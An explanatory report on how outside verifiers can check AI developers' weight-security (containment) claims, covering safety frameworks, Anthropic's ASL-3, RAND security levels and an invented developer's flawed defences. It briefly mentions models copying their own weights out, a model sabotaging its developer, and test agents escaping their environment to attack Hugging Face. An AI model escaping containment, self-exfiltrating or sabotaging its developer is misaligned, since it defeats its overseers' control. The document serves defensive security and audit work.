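# Third-party verification of AI containment measures and the redacted reports that describe it

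## Containment measures and the capability thresholds that require them

Containment measures are the security controls an AI developer uses to stop people from stealing a model and to stop the model from copying itself out of the developer's systems. They mainly protect the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less. The thief needs to know the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights, and needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens of generated text (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then use the model without the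 developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

The danger a stolen model poses to the public depends on what it can do. Stealing a model that could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon endangers everyone, whereas stealing one that writes marketing copy hurts only its owner. For that reason, developers have tied the strength of their containment to the model's capabilities.

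### Frameworks and the if-then rule

Developers link capability thresholds to containment measures in a Framework, a published policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its Framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first Framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of these cover the security of model weights, and nine contain capability thresholds. European and Californian rules now refer to Frameworks.

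A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protection. The developer pairs each threshold with a containment requirement, the standard that containment measures must meet once a model reaches the threshold. Together they form a rule of the form "if the model can do this, its weights must be at least this secure".

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, use more technical terms for the same pairing, taken from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Siméon Campos and colleagues. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, and a key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable target for how well a protection works. In these terms, a capability threshold is a KRI threshold, and a containment requirement is a containment KCI threshold. KRI thresholds are broader than capability thresholds because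 a KRI can also track things outside the model, such as the growing skill of attackers.

Developers should decide in advance which containment measures each capability threshold requires. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study of the twelve policies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that dangerous abilities may arrive unexpectedly, before adequate safeguards exist, and that some of the harms could be irreversible. Strong security can also take years to build, according to RAND, so a company that starts work only when the test results come in starts too late. The SaferAI scheme further requires the developer to show, using a model of how harm could occur, that meeting the containment requirement keeps the remaining risk below the level it has said it will accept. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown this. The developer must also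 commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot meet the requirement.

The containment requirements vary a good deal in how specific they are. The Emirati company G42 wrote that a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind pointed to security levels that RAND had defined. Meta's text limits access to a small number of experts for its most dangerous category, but doesn't say what this measure has to achieve. OpenAI declined to say what would count as sufficient containment. An outside checker could make some use of G42's and Google DeepMind's requirements as standards, but would have to supply its own standard for OpenAI.

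### Deployment measures and assurance processes

Frameworks also include deployment measures, which guard against misuse by people who reach the model through the developer's own service. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor for suspicious patterns of use. These measures depend heavily on containment, because someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines without the filters and can probably train away the refusals with little effort.

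Assurance processes supply positive evidence that a model is safe when containment and deployment measures are not enough. They matter most for the risk that the model itself pursues goals its developers did not intend. They usually take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. A single capability threshold can require both containment and assurance. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to secure the weights to a stated standard and also write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks from misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them.

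Definitions of containment vary, even within SaferAI's work. The glossary of *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines it broadly, as controlling access to the AI system. Stelling and colleagues narrow it to information security against theft and self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out), and they use that definition when they assess the twelve Frameworks.

### One pairing in full: Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

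Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pairs capability thresholds with the protections they require, which it sorts into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 2.2, which revised the treatment of insiders, took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. Under that version, every Anthropic model had to meet ASL-2, whose security requirements were meant to stop most opportunistic thieves.

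The first threshold to trigger ASL-3 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic committed to treating a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This happened almost at once with Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes applying the standard as a precaution that the company might reverse if later testing showed the model was below the threshold.

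The policy requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It lists the attackers this covers: hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic left these attackers out because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to what they can already do.

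The ASL-3 standard covers only some employees. In a footnote, Anthropic promises controls against insiders who have no access to systems that process weights. The standard does not cover insiders who have standing access, such as an engineer who works with the weights every day, or those who can request temporary access.

To claim that it meets the standard, Anthropic has to:

- set out which attackers might come for the weights and by what routes;
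- put controls in place that follow recognised security frameworks, with roughly 5 to 10% of staff working on security;
- draw up plans for audits, including independent testing by expert attackers;
- document how the protection holds where a partner company hosts the model.

For the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls and a security staff that made up 5.2% of its employees. It described four of the controls at some length, including two-party control over access to the weights. An employee who wants access must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. Allowlisting lets only approved software run on company devices. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

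The fourth control, which is less familiar, limits how fast data can leave the environments where Anthropic stores the weights. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so stealing them takes time. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, moving a single terabyte out would take more than eleven days, giving defenders time to notice and block the unusual traffic. Anthropic called its version preliminary. Experts interviewed by RAND had disagreed heatedly about rate limits, with some saying that they are extremely useful and barely inconvenience legitimate users, and others that they don't work and seriously disrupt legitimate use.

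The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, had the authority to decide whether all this met the standard. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, before going ahead. Anthropic also planned to seek comment from outside experts, but it did not need any outsider's agreement. If the two executives had found that the company fell short, they could have approved stopgap measures that gave the same level of protection. Without such measures, Anthropic would have had to delete the weights.

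### RAND's security levels as a scale of attackers

Anthropic lists attackers in its own words, while other companies use RAND's scale, which ranks security by the strongest attacker a system should withstand. The scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and each includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers that the system should withstand | Some measures that enter at this level |
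|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
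| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights, eight independent layers |

RAND based its security levels on possible attacks. It collected 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which some attacker could realistically use the attack it guards against, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of consultation. The experts rated eight of the attacks infeasible for anyone below the level of state operations, so only companies that fear a foreign intelligence agency need to plan for them.

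The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but had substantive disagreements about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND's definitions are also more tentative about SL5. A system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to". In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Work on it continues, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains a first version of requirements for AI data centres at that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the know-how behind models, with a separate set of five levels.

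The SL numbers in Frameworks refer to RAND's lists of security measures, which RAND says are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. RAND also warns that judging whether a real system conforms to a level is difficult and even controversial. The levels don't specify how much security a given model needs, so the Framework has to set that through its capability threshold. ASL-3 and SL3 also offer different protection despite their similar names. Anthropic cites RAND's report as guidance for ASL-3 without claiming an SL number, and SL3 covers insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out.

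### Two meanings of containment

"Containment" can also mean keeping an AI agent inside its test environment. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and developers test risky abilities in closed environments that should keep it from reaching the outside world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI describes the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

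The two kinds of failure can occur separately. An agent may act on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and a thief can copy weights while no agent is running. Both occur together when an agent escapes and copies its own weights out. From here on, "containment" means protecting weights against theft and self-exfiltration. The report returns to the containment of agents when it covers the 2026 disputes over what outside evaluators may publish.

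### What a reader of a Framework cannot check

Stelling and colleagues took the twelve Frameworks at face value, and they acknowledge that a company may protect its models better or worse than it claims in writing. xAI, for example, committed in its Framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The SaferAI researchers argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it promises.

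Amazon describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards, whereas xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's description tells readers far more, but they still have only Amazon's word that the controls are running.

Showing that containment measures are sufficient is harder than showing that they are running, and none of the twelve companies had offered proof that its measures met its own requirement. A long list of controls is not proof, because the routes to the weights are often independent of one another. As RAND points out, money spent on keeping out malicious code does not make up for a weak defence against bribery, and one extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine can defeat otherwise thorough security.

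## What a verifier has to establish

When a developer says that its containment measures are sufficient, it is making several claims at once. A verifier, the outside person or organisation that checks them, has to take the claims separately, because good evidence for one may tell nothing about the next. There are six:

1. The developer has stated its containment requirement precisely enough that the measures could fail it.
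2. The measures exist as the developer describes them.
3. The measures keep operating over time.
4. Together, the measures suffice against the attackers that the requirement names.
5. The developer showed all this before the model crossed the capability threshold.
6. The result still holds after the model, the staff or the systems change.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside auditors verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Verifying containment requires both. A verifier can usually determine whether a measure exists by inspecting it. Deciding whether the measures are sufficient requires judging what an attacker could do, and two competent verifiers may disagree.

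An invented developer called Larkfield will serve as the example. Larkfield is training a model that may soon be able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In its Framework, it promises that organised criminal groups will not be able to steal the weights of such a model. The weights take up two terabytes, and copies of them run on forty servers that answer customers' requests. Larkfield relies on five measures:

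- **Two-person approval.** Employees cannot open or copy the weight files without a colleague's consent.
- **Encrypted storage.** The files stay encrypted on disk, and only in approved locations.
- **Software allowlisting.** Staff laptops run only approved programs.
- **Outbound rate limit.** Each server can send out at most one megabyte per second.
- **Traffic monitoring.** Security staff review unusual outbound traffic every 24 hours.

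### A requirement that can fail

Nobody can test Larkfield's promise as it stands, because it doesn't say how skilled the criminals are, how much money and time they have, or whether they may bribe someone. If a test team broke in, Larkfield could reply that the team was better than any criminal group. So the verifier has to get the terms fixed before testing starts. Larkfield agrees that ten skilled hackers with $1 million and six months, who start with no access but can hack or bribe any one employee, must not be able to get a full copy of the weights out. The measures fail if a test team with those means succeeds, or if the verifier finds a route that such a group could use with the same means and that no measure blocks.

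Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), compared the security claims of four companies that had just conceded that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but did not say against which attackers, so no test result could have contradicted the claim. xAI claimed protection against "a motivated non-state actor", which could be shown to be false, but gave no evidence for it. Stein-Perlman thought the claim very implausible. Google DeepMind said that it had implemented SL2, the second-lowest level on RAND's security scale. Stein-Perlman believed this but considered it inadequate, because he thought models of that ability required SL3.

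DeepMind's case is awkward for a verifier because a company can state a testable requirement and meet it, but have set it too low. A verifier who checks measures against the company's own requirement will correctly report a pass. Readers can only see the problem if the verifier prints the requirement next to the result.

The requirement should also state whether it covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used "containment" to cover both self-exfiltration and theft, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a commentary on the next version. That version covered only security against theft. The difference matters because a model already runs on the machines that hold its weights, so it doesn't have to break in.

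In the same rewrite, Anthropic also stopped listing specific safeguards for ASL-3 and instead set an outcome for the safeguards to achieve. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic explains that it wanted room to adapt its safeguards as it learned more. An outcome is closer than a list to what the public cares about, which is whether a thief can get the weights. But it is harder to check, and the check depends more on the verifier's judgement.

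### Measures that exist and keep operating

To check that Larkfield's measures exist, the verifier reads the settings on all forty servers, tries to run an unapproved program on a staff laptop, tries to open the weights without a second person, and searches for copies outside the approved locations. Everything the verifier finds matches Larkfield's description. The next section covers testing methods and the access they require.

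The verifier has to distinguish working controls from planned ones, because company documents can mix the two. Anthropic, for example, defined its Safeguards Report, the internal document its executives use to decide whether the company meets a standard, as covering the "planned implementation" of safeguards and evidence of their "expected effectiveness". Executives may reasonably rely on plans and expectations for a system they are still building, but a verifier who repeats such a document's conclusions has not yet checked that the safeguards are running.

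A control that works on the day of a visit may have been off the week before, so the verifier also needs records. Larkfield's staff requested access to the weights 900 times in six months. Suppose the verifier picks 60 of those requests at random and finds that a second person approved each one. If 5% of all requests had lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have come out clean less than one time in twenty (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046), so the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% lacked approval. But 5% of 900 is 45 requests, and a thief needs only one unapproved request. Sampling is too weak for this measure, so the verifier uses a program to check all 900 requests and finds that every one was approved. The daily traffic reviews also took place throughout the six months, including over the holidays.

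A verifier has to check exceptions to controls just as carefully. Companies routinely exempt a machine or a team from a control that would stop urgent work, and some exemptions stay in place after they are no longer needed. At the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better figures on how promptly it closed them. Anthropic was candid about this, but outsiders could not learn how many exceptions there were or whether any affected the model weights, which a verifier with access to the list could find out in an afternoon.

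### Compliance and sufficiency

A compliance auditor compares a company's controls with a list, which may come from an industry standard or from the company's own description. Anthropic had several such certifications when it activated ASL-3. They included a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an accounting firm tests whether controls worked over a period of months, and an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how a company manages information security overall. Both are useful evidence that controls exist and operate, but neither includes a judgement on whether a criminal group could steal a particular model's weights. Anthropic did not claim otherwise, and wrote that it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it had in mind.

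A review of compliance with a company's own Framework can be just as narrow. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In an October 2024 account of its first year under the policy, on a page it has updated since, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of capability tests three days late, that the delay had let its staff improve them, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had put safety at much risk. A procedural reviewer would have marked the delay as a breach, though it probably did some good, and might have passed a weak test that took place on time.

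Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They want auditors to be free to set their own criteria instead of checking a company against criteria it picked itself. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from one component studied in isolation. This mistake is easy to make with containment, because there can be a gap between measures that each work.

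Larkfield has such a gap. A compliance auditor would pass all five of its measures, since each does what Larkfield says it does. To judge sufficiency, the verifier starts from the attacker and follows a theft from beginning to end. Anthropic's own threat model offers a way of organising this. It covers four ways in (employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins and cloud systems), then the step from limited access to greater access, and finally the removal of the data. The verifier works out the following route at Larkfield:

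1. The criminals trick an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page. Allowlisting doesn't help, because they run nothing on the laptop.
2. The engineer's account can install software on the forty servers. Two-person approval applies to employees who open the weight files, but the software that serves customers reads the weights all day without anyone's consent. The criminals install their own program beside it.
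3. The servers have to decrypt the weights to use them, so encrypted storage doesn't help either.
4. At one megabyte per second, a single server would need 23 days to send out two terabytes. The limit applies to each server separately, though. Forty servers that each send a different fortieth of the file finish in just under fourteen hours.
5. Security staff review the traffic every 24 hours. A theft that starts right after one review is over ten hours before the next.

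The measures therefore fail the requirement. Larkfield fixes this by capping the servers' combined outbound traffic at four megabytes per second. Copying the weights would then take almost six days, which would give staff several chances to notice and stop it.

After the repair, the verifier has shown that the routes they examined are closed and that a test team with the agreed means did not find another. This doesn't prove that no other route exists, and the strength of the evidence depends on how complete the list of routes was. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to reach model weights is a reasonable starting point, but a company's own engineers will know of routes that no general catalogue contains. A finding of sufficiency should list the routes examined so that others can point out any that are missing.

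### Verification before the model crosses the threshold

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, so the date of the evidence matters as much as its quality. Suppose a developer completes its containment measures three weeks after its model becomes dangerous. A verifier who tests them then can report that they work, but not whether anyone copied the weights during those three weeks. Logs from that period may help, but only if the developer was already keeping them and an intruder could not have altered them. Nobody had checked those controls at the time.

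Developers also learn late that a model has crossed a threshold, because they rely on test results that come at intervals. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran a full round of tests when a model had gained the equivalent of four times the computing power since the last round, or six months of other improvements. It aimed to reach a decision within about a month. A model could therefore have had a dangerous ability for some weeks before anyone at the company knew. The policy also took into account that a thief might take a model still below the threshold and improve it until it crossed. For both reasons, containment has to be ready well before the test result that formally requires it. Stelling and colleagues similarly call for safety margins in the thresholds themselves.

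Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, did not need ASL-3, but it had improved on some of the weapons-related tests. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next frontier model, whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready in advance and expected to have to refine them. It had also promised to pause the training of any model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place.

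Outside verification could come later, because ASL-3 required only plans for audits. Anthropic could satisfy the standard before anyone had carried out the audits. The plans were good because outsiders would attack the systems, check the threat model, and sample the controls to see whether they operated. At the launch, Anthropic reported that outside audits of an early design had produced important suggestions for improvement, but it did not report an outside judgement that the finished measures were sufficient.

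Some early verification work will be wasted because the systems will change before the model is ready. That is a reason to plan a short second check, but it is a weak reason to wait, because the harm from waiting falls on people outside the company.

At Larkfield, the verifier finds the gap in April. Larkfield installs the new cap, and the verifier tests it on 12 May. The model is still clearly below the capability threshold on 20 May and above it on 2 June. It therefore crossed the threshold after the verifier had tested the repair, so the claim about timing holds. If the verifier had tested the cap on 20 June instead, the weights would have been without proven protection for between 18 and 31 days.

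### After the model, staff or systems change

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies constantly change their models and software. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Regular deep reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as governance. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would track settings that can change overnight.

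Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. That is a sensible minimum, but an AI company can change a lot in a year. New methods of attack can also make existing measures inadequate even if the model doesn't change, as Stelling and colleagues note.

The verifier at Larkfield attaches three conditions to the finding:

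- Copying the full weights must take at least 72 hours, three times the interval between traffic reviews.
- No more than 20 people may be able to install software on the servers.
- The weights must stay in Larkfield's own data centre.

In August, Larkfield's engineers compress the model to half a terabyte to make it cheaper to run. The five measures and the new cap are unchanged, but a thief copying the weights at four megabytes per second would now need only about 35 hours, so the finding lapses. The weights may still be safe, since 35 hours is longer than 24, but the margin the verifier relied on is gone. Larkfield has to lower the cap, review its traffic more often or ask for a new assessment.

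### When the requirement changes: insiders and ASL-3

A developer can also change the requirement itself. Anthropic did so on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Until then, the ASL-3 Security Standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to every insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

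Anthropic gave a reason in the changelog for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. The danger at the weapons threshold comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. At the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, Anthropic mainly feared that the model itself would sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft. The company describes the change as a "minor revision" on its page of policy versions.

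Stein-Perlman called the exclusion "dubious". He thought that it probably covered many people, and that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can hack an insider. He presumed, without offering inside evidence, that Anthropic had made the change because it could not meet the old standard. His argument about hacking is stronger. Anthropic's reasons address employees who steal a model themselves, but not outsiders who hack an employee's account, which is how the theft at Larkfield happens. The ASL-3 standard still covered criminal groups, so one could argue that it also covered a hacked engineer. A verifier would have to ask Anthropic which reading it intended. Stein-Perlman also feared that criminals who stole a model might publish it, making it available to the large numbers of users that concerned Anthropic.

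Six months later, a disagreement emerged over who counted as an insider. Oliver Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), pointed out that Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that such a team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could physically access the machines and extract the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He later told Habryka that the May change dealt with the concern. A second Anthropic employee took "insider" to include people with authorised access at partner companies, which would put Habryka's scenario outside the standard.

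Habryka estimated that this reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Nobody outside the company could check either figure. Two careful readers differed by a factor of twenty or more over the same footnote, which is a strong reason to settle definitions before a test.

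A report that Anthropic "meets ASL-3" would have meant different things on 13 May and 15 May 2025. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic published a changelog and a marked-up comparison of the two texts. Stelling and colleagues observe that without such records, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified adjustment from a weakened commitment. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 with a policy that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, commits it to keeping at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. By July 2026 Anthropic had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version that year.

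Larkfield's verifier would therefore put the version and date of the Framework at the top of the report, quote the requirement in full, and explain how they interpret each word that someone might dispute. For example, the agreed requirement lets the attackers hack or bribe "any one employee", so the verifier would state whether that includes a contractor who maintains the servers.

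## How containment is tested and what access that takes

Once a developer has agreed to a requirement that its systems could fail, the verifier needs evidence of whether they meet it. The verifier can read documents, question staff, inspect the systems, have a team attack the systems, use mathematical proofs for parts of the software, and monitor the systems over time. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order and requires deeper access. Formal proof fits the order least well, because it is stronger than any test but covers only small parts of a system.

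### Documents and interviews

For a document review, the developer hands over its threat model, network diagrams, descriptions of controls and earlier audit reports, perhaps with a safety case that ties them together. The verifier checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The review is cheap and can start before the developer has built anything. At Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, a careful reader could have noticed from the documents alone that the outbound limit applied to each server separately.

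*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the forum's members use outside assessors. It lists some errors that reviewers find in safety arguments, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety or being too confident about what attackers can't do. The report also notes that documents describe the design a company intended, which may differ from the system it runs.

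In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025), Amazon cites third-party design reviews as validation for one of its strongest claims, which is that nobody, including its own staff, can get into the core of the servers in its cloud. A design review can show that servers built to the design would keep people out, but somebody has to inspect a particular server to find out whether it follows the design.

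Interviews help the verifier compare what the documents describe with what staff do. The verifier talks to the people who operate the controls, preferably without their managers, and asks how they do the work. At Larkfield, the verifier might ask the night-shift engineer what happens when a server fails at 3 a.m. and the colleague who must approve access is asleep. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in several departments to compare decisions in practice with written policy. They also want auditors to know who produced each document and what incentives the writers had, since that affects how far to trust it.

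Interviews are weak evidence of security, even when everyone is honest. An engineer may mistakenly believe that an outbound limit applies to all forty servers combined, when it applies to each one separately. Interviews mostly help the verifier decide where to look next.

### Settings and logs

The verifier needs read-only access to the live systems and their records to inspect settings and logs. Inspecting them gives the first direct evidence that measures exist and have been operating. The checks of Larkfield's servers and its 900 access requests were inspections of this kind.

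Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may inspect the wrong thing, such as a test setup that differs from the one customers use, or only the company's best-known model. Developers keep many versions of a model, including snapshots from training, previews for partners and variants adapted for single customers. Some weights may be in a data centre that a customer controls. Any of these copies may be worth stealing, so the verifier should first list them all and then test whether the list is complete.

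One way to test containment is compute accounting, which tracks a company's use of computing power and compares it with what the company has declared. An undeclared copy of a model that answers requests all day will show up as unexplained use, but a copy stored on an idle disk won't. Compute accounting is also technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to trust companies' figures in all but the most demanding audits.

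Verifiers can use logs to check past events. Amazon, for example, keeps records of physical entry to its data centres for at least ten years. Because intruders may alter logs, the most demanding audits call for logs in which any tampering can be detected. Even a complete, accurate log covers only past events, so verifiers can't use it to determine what a capable attacker could do in the future.

### Attack exercises

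In an attack exercise, a team of specialists tries to defeat the containment measures with the developer's permission. The verifier and the developer settle the design in writing beforehand:

- **The attacker.** The team stands in for a named class of attacker, with a fixed budget, period, level of skill and starting access. At Larkfield, that means ten skilled hackers with $1 million and six months.
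- **The target.** The team tries to remove a decoy file of the same size as the weights, stored and protected in the same way. Nobody has to handle the real weights.
- **Who knows.** If the security staff know the dates, the exercise can't measure how quickly they notice a real intrusion.
- **The limits.** The rules protect customers and bystanders, and name someone who can stop the exercise at any time.

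The verifier gets a record of how far the team went, which measures stopped it and when anyone noticed. That record is useful even when the team fails. Suppose Larkfield's attackers spend all six months trying to get hold of an employee's account and never succeed. The record would show that the exercise tested only the company's logins. A second exercise could give the team an engineer's account at the start, which would test the servers, the outbound limit and the traffic reviews. This start is fair because the requirement already allows the attackers to hack or bribe one employee.

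Some attackers are hard to imitate. A test team can't threaten an employee's family, and no commercial firm has the resources of a major intelligence agency. If containment holds against a team imitating a criminal group, that is evidence that it would hold against criminal groups, but very little evidence that it would hold against states. The Frontier Model Forum writes that when testers try to get past a model's own safeguards, such as its refusals, the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and even expert teams can miss new methods. The same applies to attempts to steal the weights.

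### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a team makes a number of independent attempts and all of them fail. Statistics gives a simple bound on what the verifier can conclude. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 clean attempts, the success rate could still be as high as roughly 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). After 300, it could be as high as about 1%. The approximation is poor for very few attempts. By the exact formula, the true rate could be as high as 95% after a single clean attempt. The same rule applies to the sample of 60 access requests in the previous section, since 3/60 is 5%.

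If ten criminal groups each tried once to steal Larkfield's weights, with a 10% chance of success each, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 attempts. If each were a full exercise with $1 million and six months, all 300 would cost $300 million and take 150 years to run one after another.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the others. A real group of attackers that fails learns which measure stopped it and tries something else. It can also wait for a holiday, a botched software update or news of a flaw in a program that Larkfield uses. Its chance of success can therefore rise with each attempt, so thirty past failures don't put an upper limit on the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

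The test attempts are rarely independent either. Thirty tries by one team reflect the same habits and blind spots. If the team never thinks of the one route that works, it will report thirty failures, while an attacker who knows that route may succeed every time. The bound applies only to attackers who behave like the testers, and to the system as it was during the test. The 3/n figure is best read as the minimum uncertainty that remains after a clean result.

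Repeating the same exercise is therefore a poor way to gain confidence. A verifier would do better to hire a second team with a different background, start the exercises from different points inside the company, and compare the routes the teams tried with the list of routes the finding relies on.

### Formal proof of components

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property in every possible state and for every possible input. Engineers need the program's code, a precise specification of what it should do, and a list of assumptions about everything it depends on, such as the processor, to produce one. If the assumptions hold, the program has the property. Testing cannot establish this, because testers can only try some of the inputs.

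Amazon describes in its Framework how it uses formal methods for security components, including encryption algorithms, the systems that decide who may do what, a feature that removes permissions people don't need, and parts of its network security. Its engineers write an ideal model of a component and then prove that the real code has all the model's properties. The proofs rerun automatically whenever the code changes, and Amazon rejects any change that fails them. Rerunning the proofs is valuable to a verifier because they would otherwise be out of date after the first edit to the code.

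One such component is the Nitro Isolation Engine, built by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. It keeps customers' virtual machines (the separate computers they rent) apart when several share one physical server. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs. They show that the engine meets its specification, that unauthorised parties can't read a virtual machine's private data except what the specification allows out, and that operations on one virtual machine don't alter another's private data.

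A verifier would need to record the limits of each of these results. Mulligan announced in December 2025 that AWS had proved correct behaviour "for all operations". In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the company's June 2026 announcement of the general release, Saidi describes a narrower scope, in which the proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS plans to extend them. Both announcements concern servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, but Amazon trains and runs its AI models on machines with GPUs or its own Trainium chips. Neither writer claims that the proofs apply to those machines.

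The proofs also rest on assumptions. Saidi names two: that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, makes no mistakes. Researchers can sometimes remove such an assumption with more work. The first correctness proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, relied on the compiler, hand-written low-level code, hardware and start-up code all being correct, according to *seL4*. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output. Reviewers still check the start-up code and some other low-level parts by hand, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

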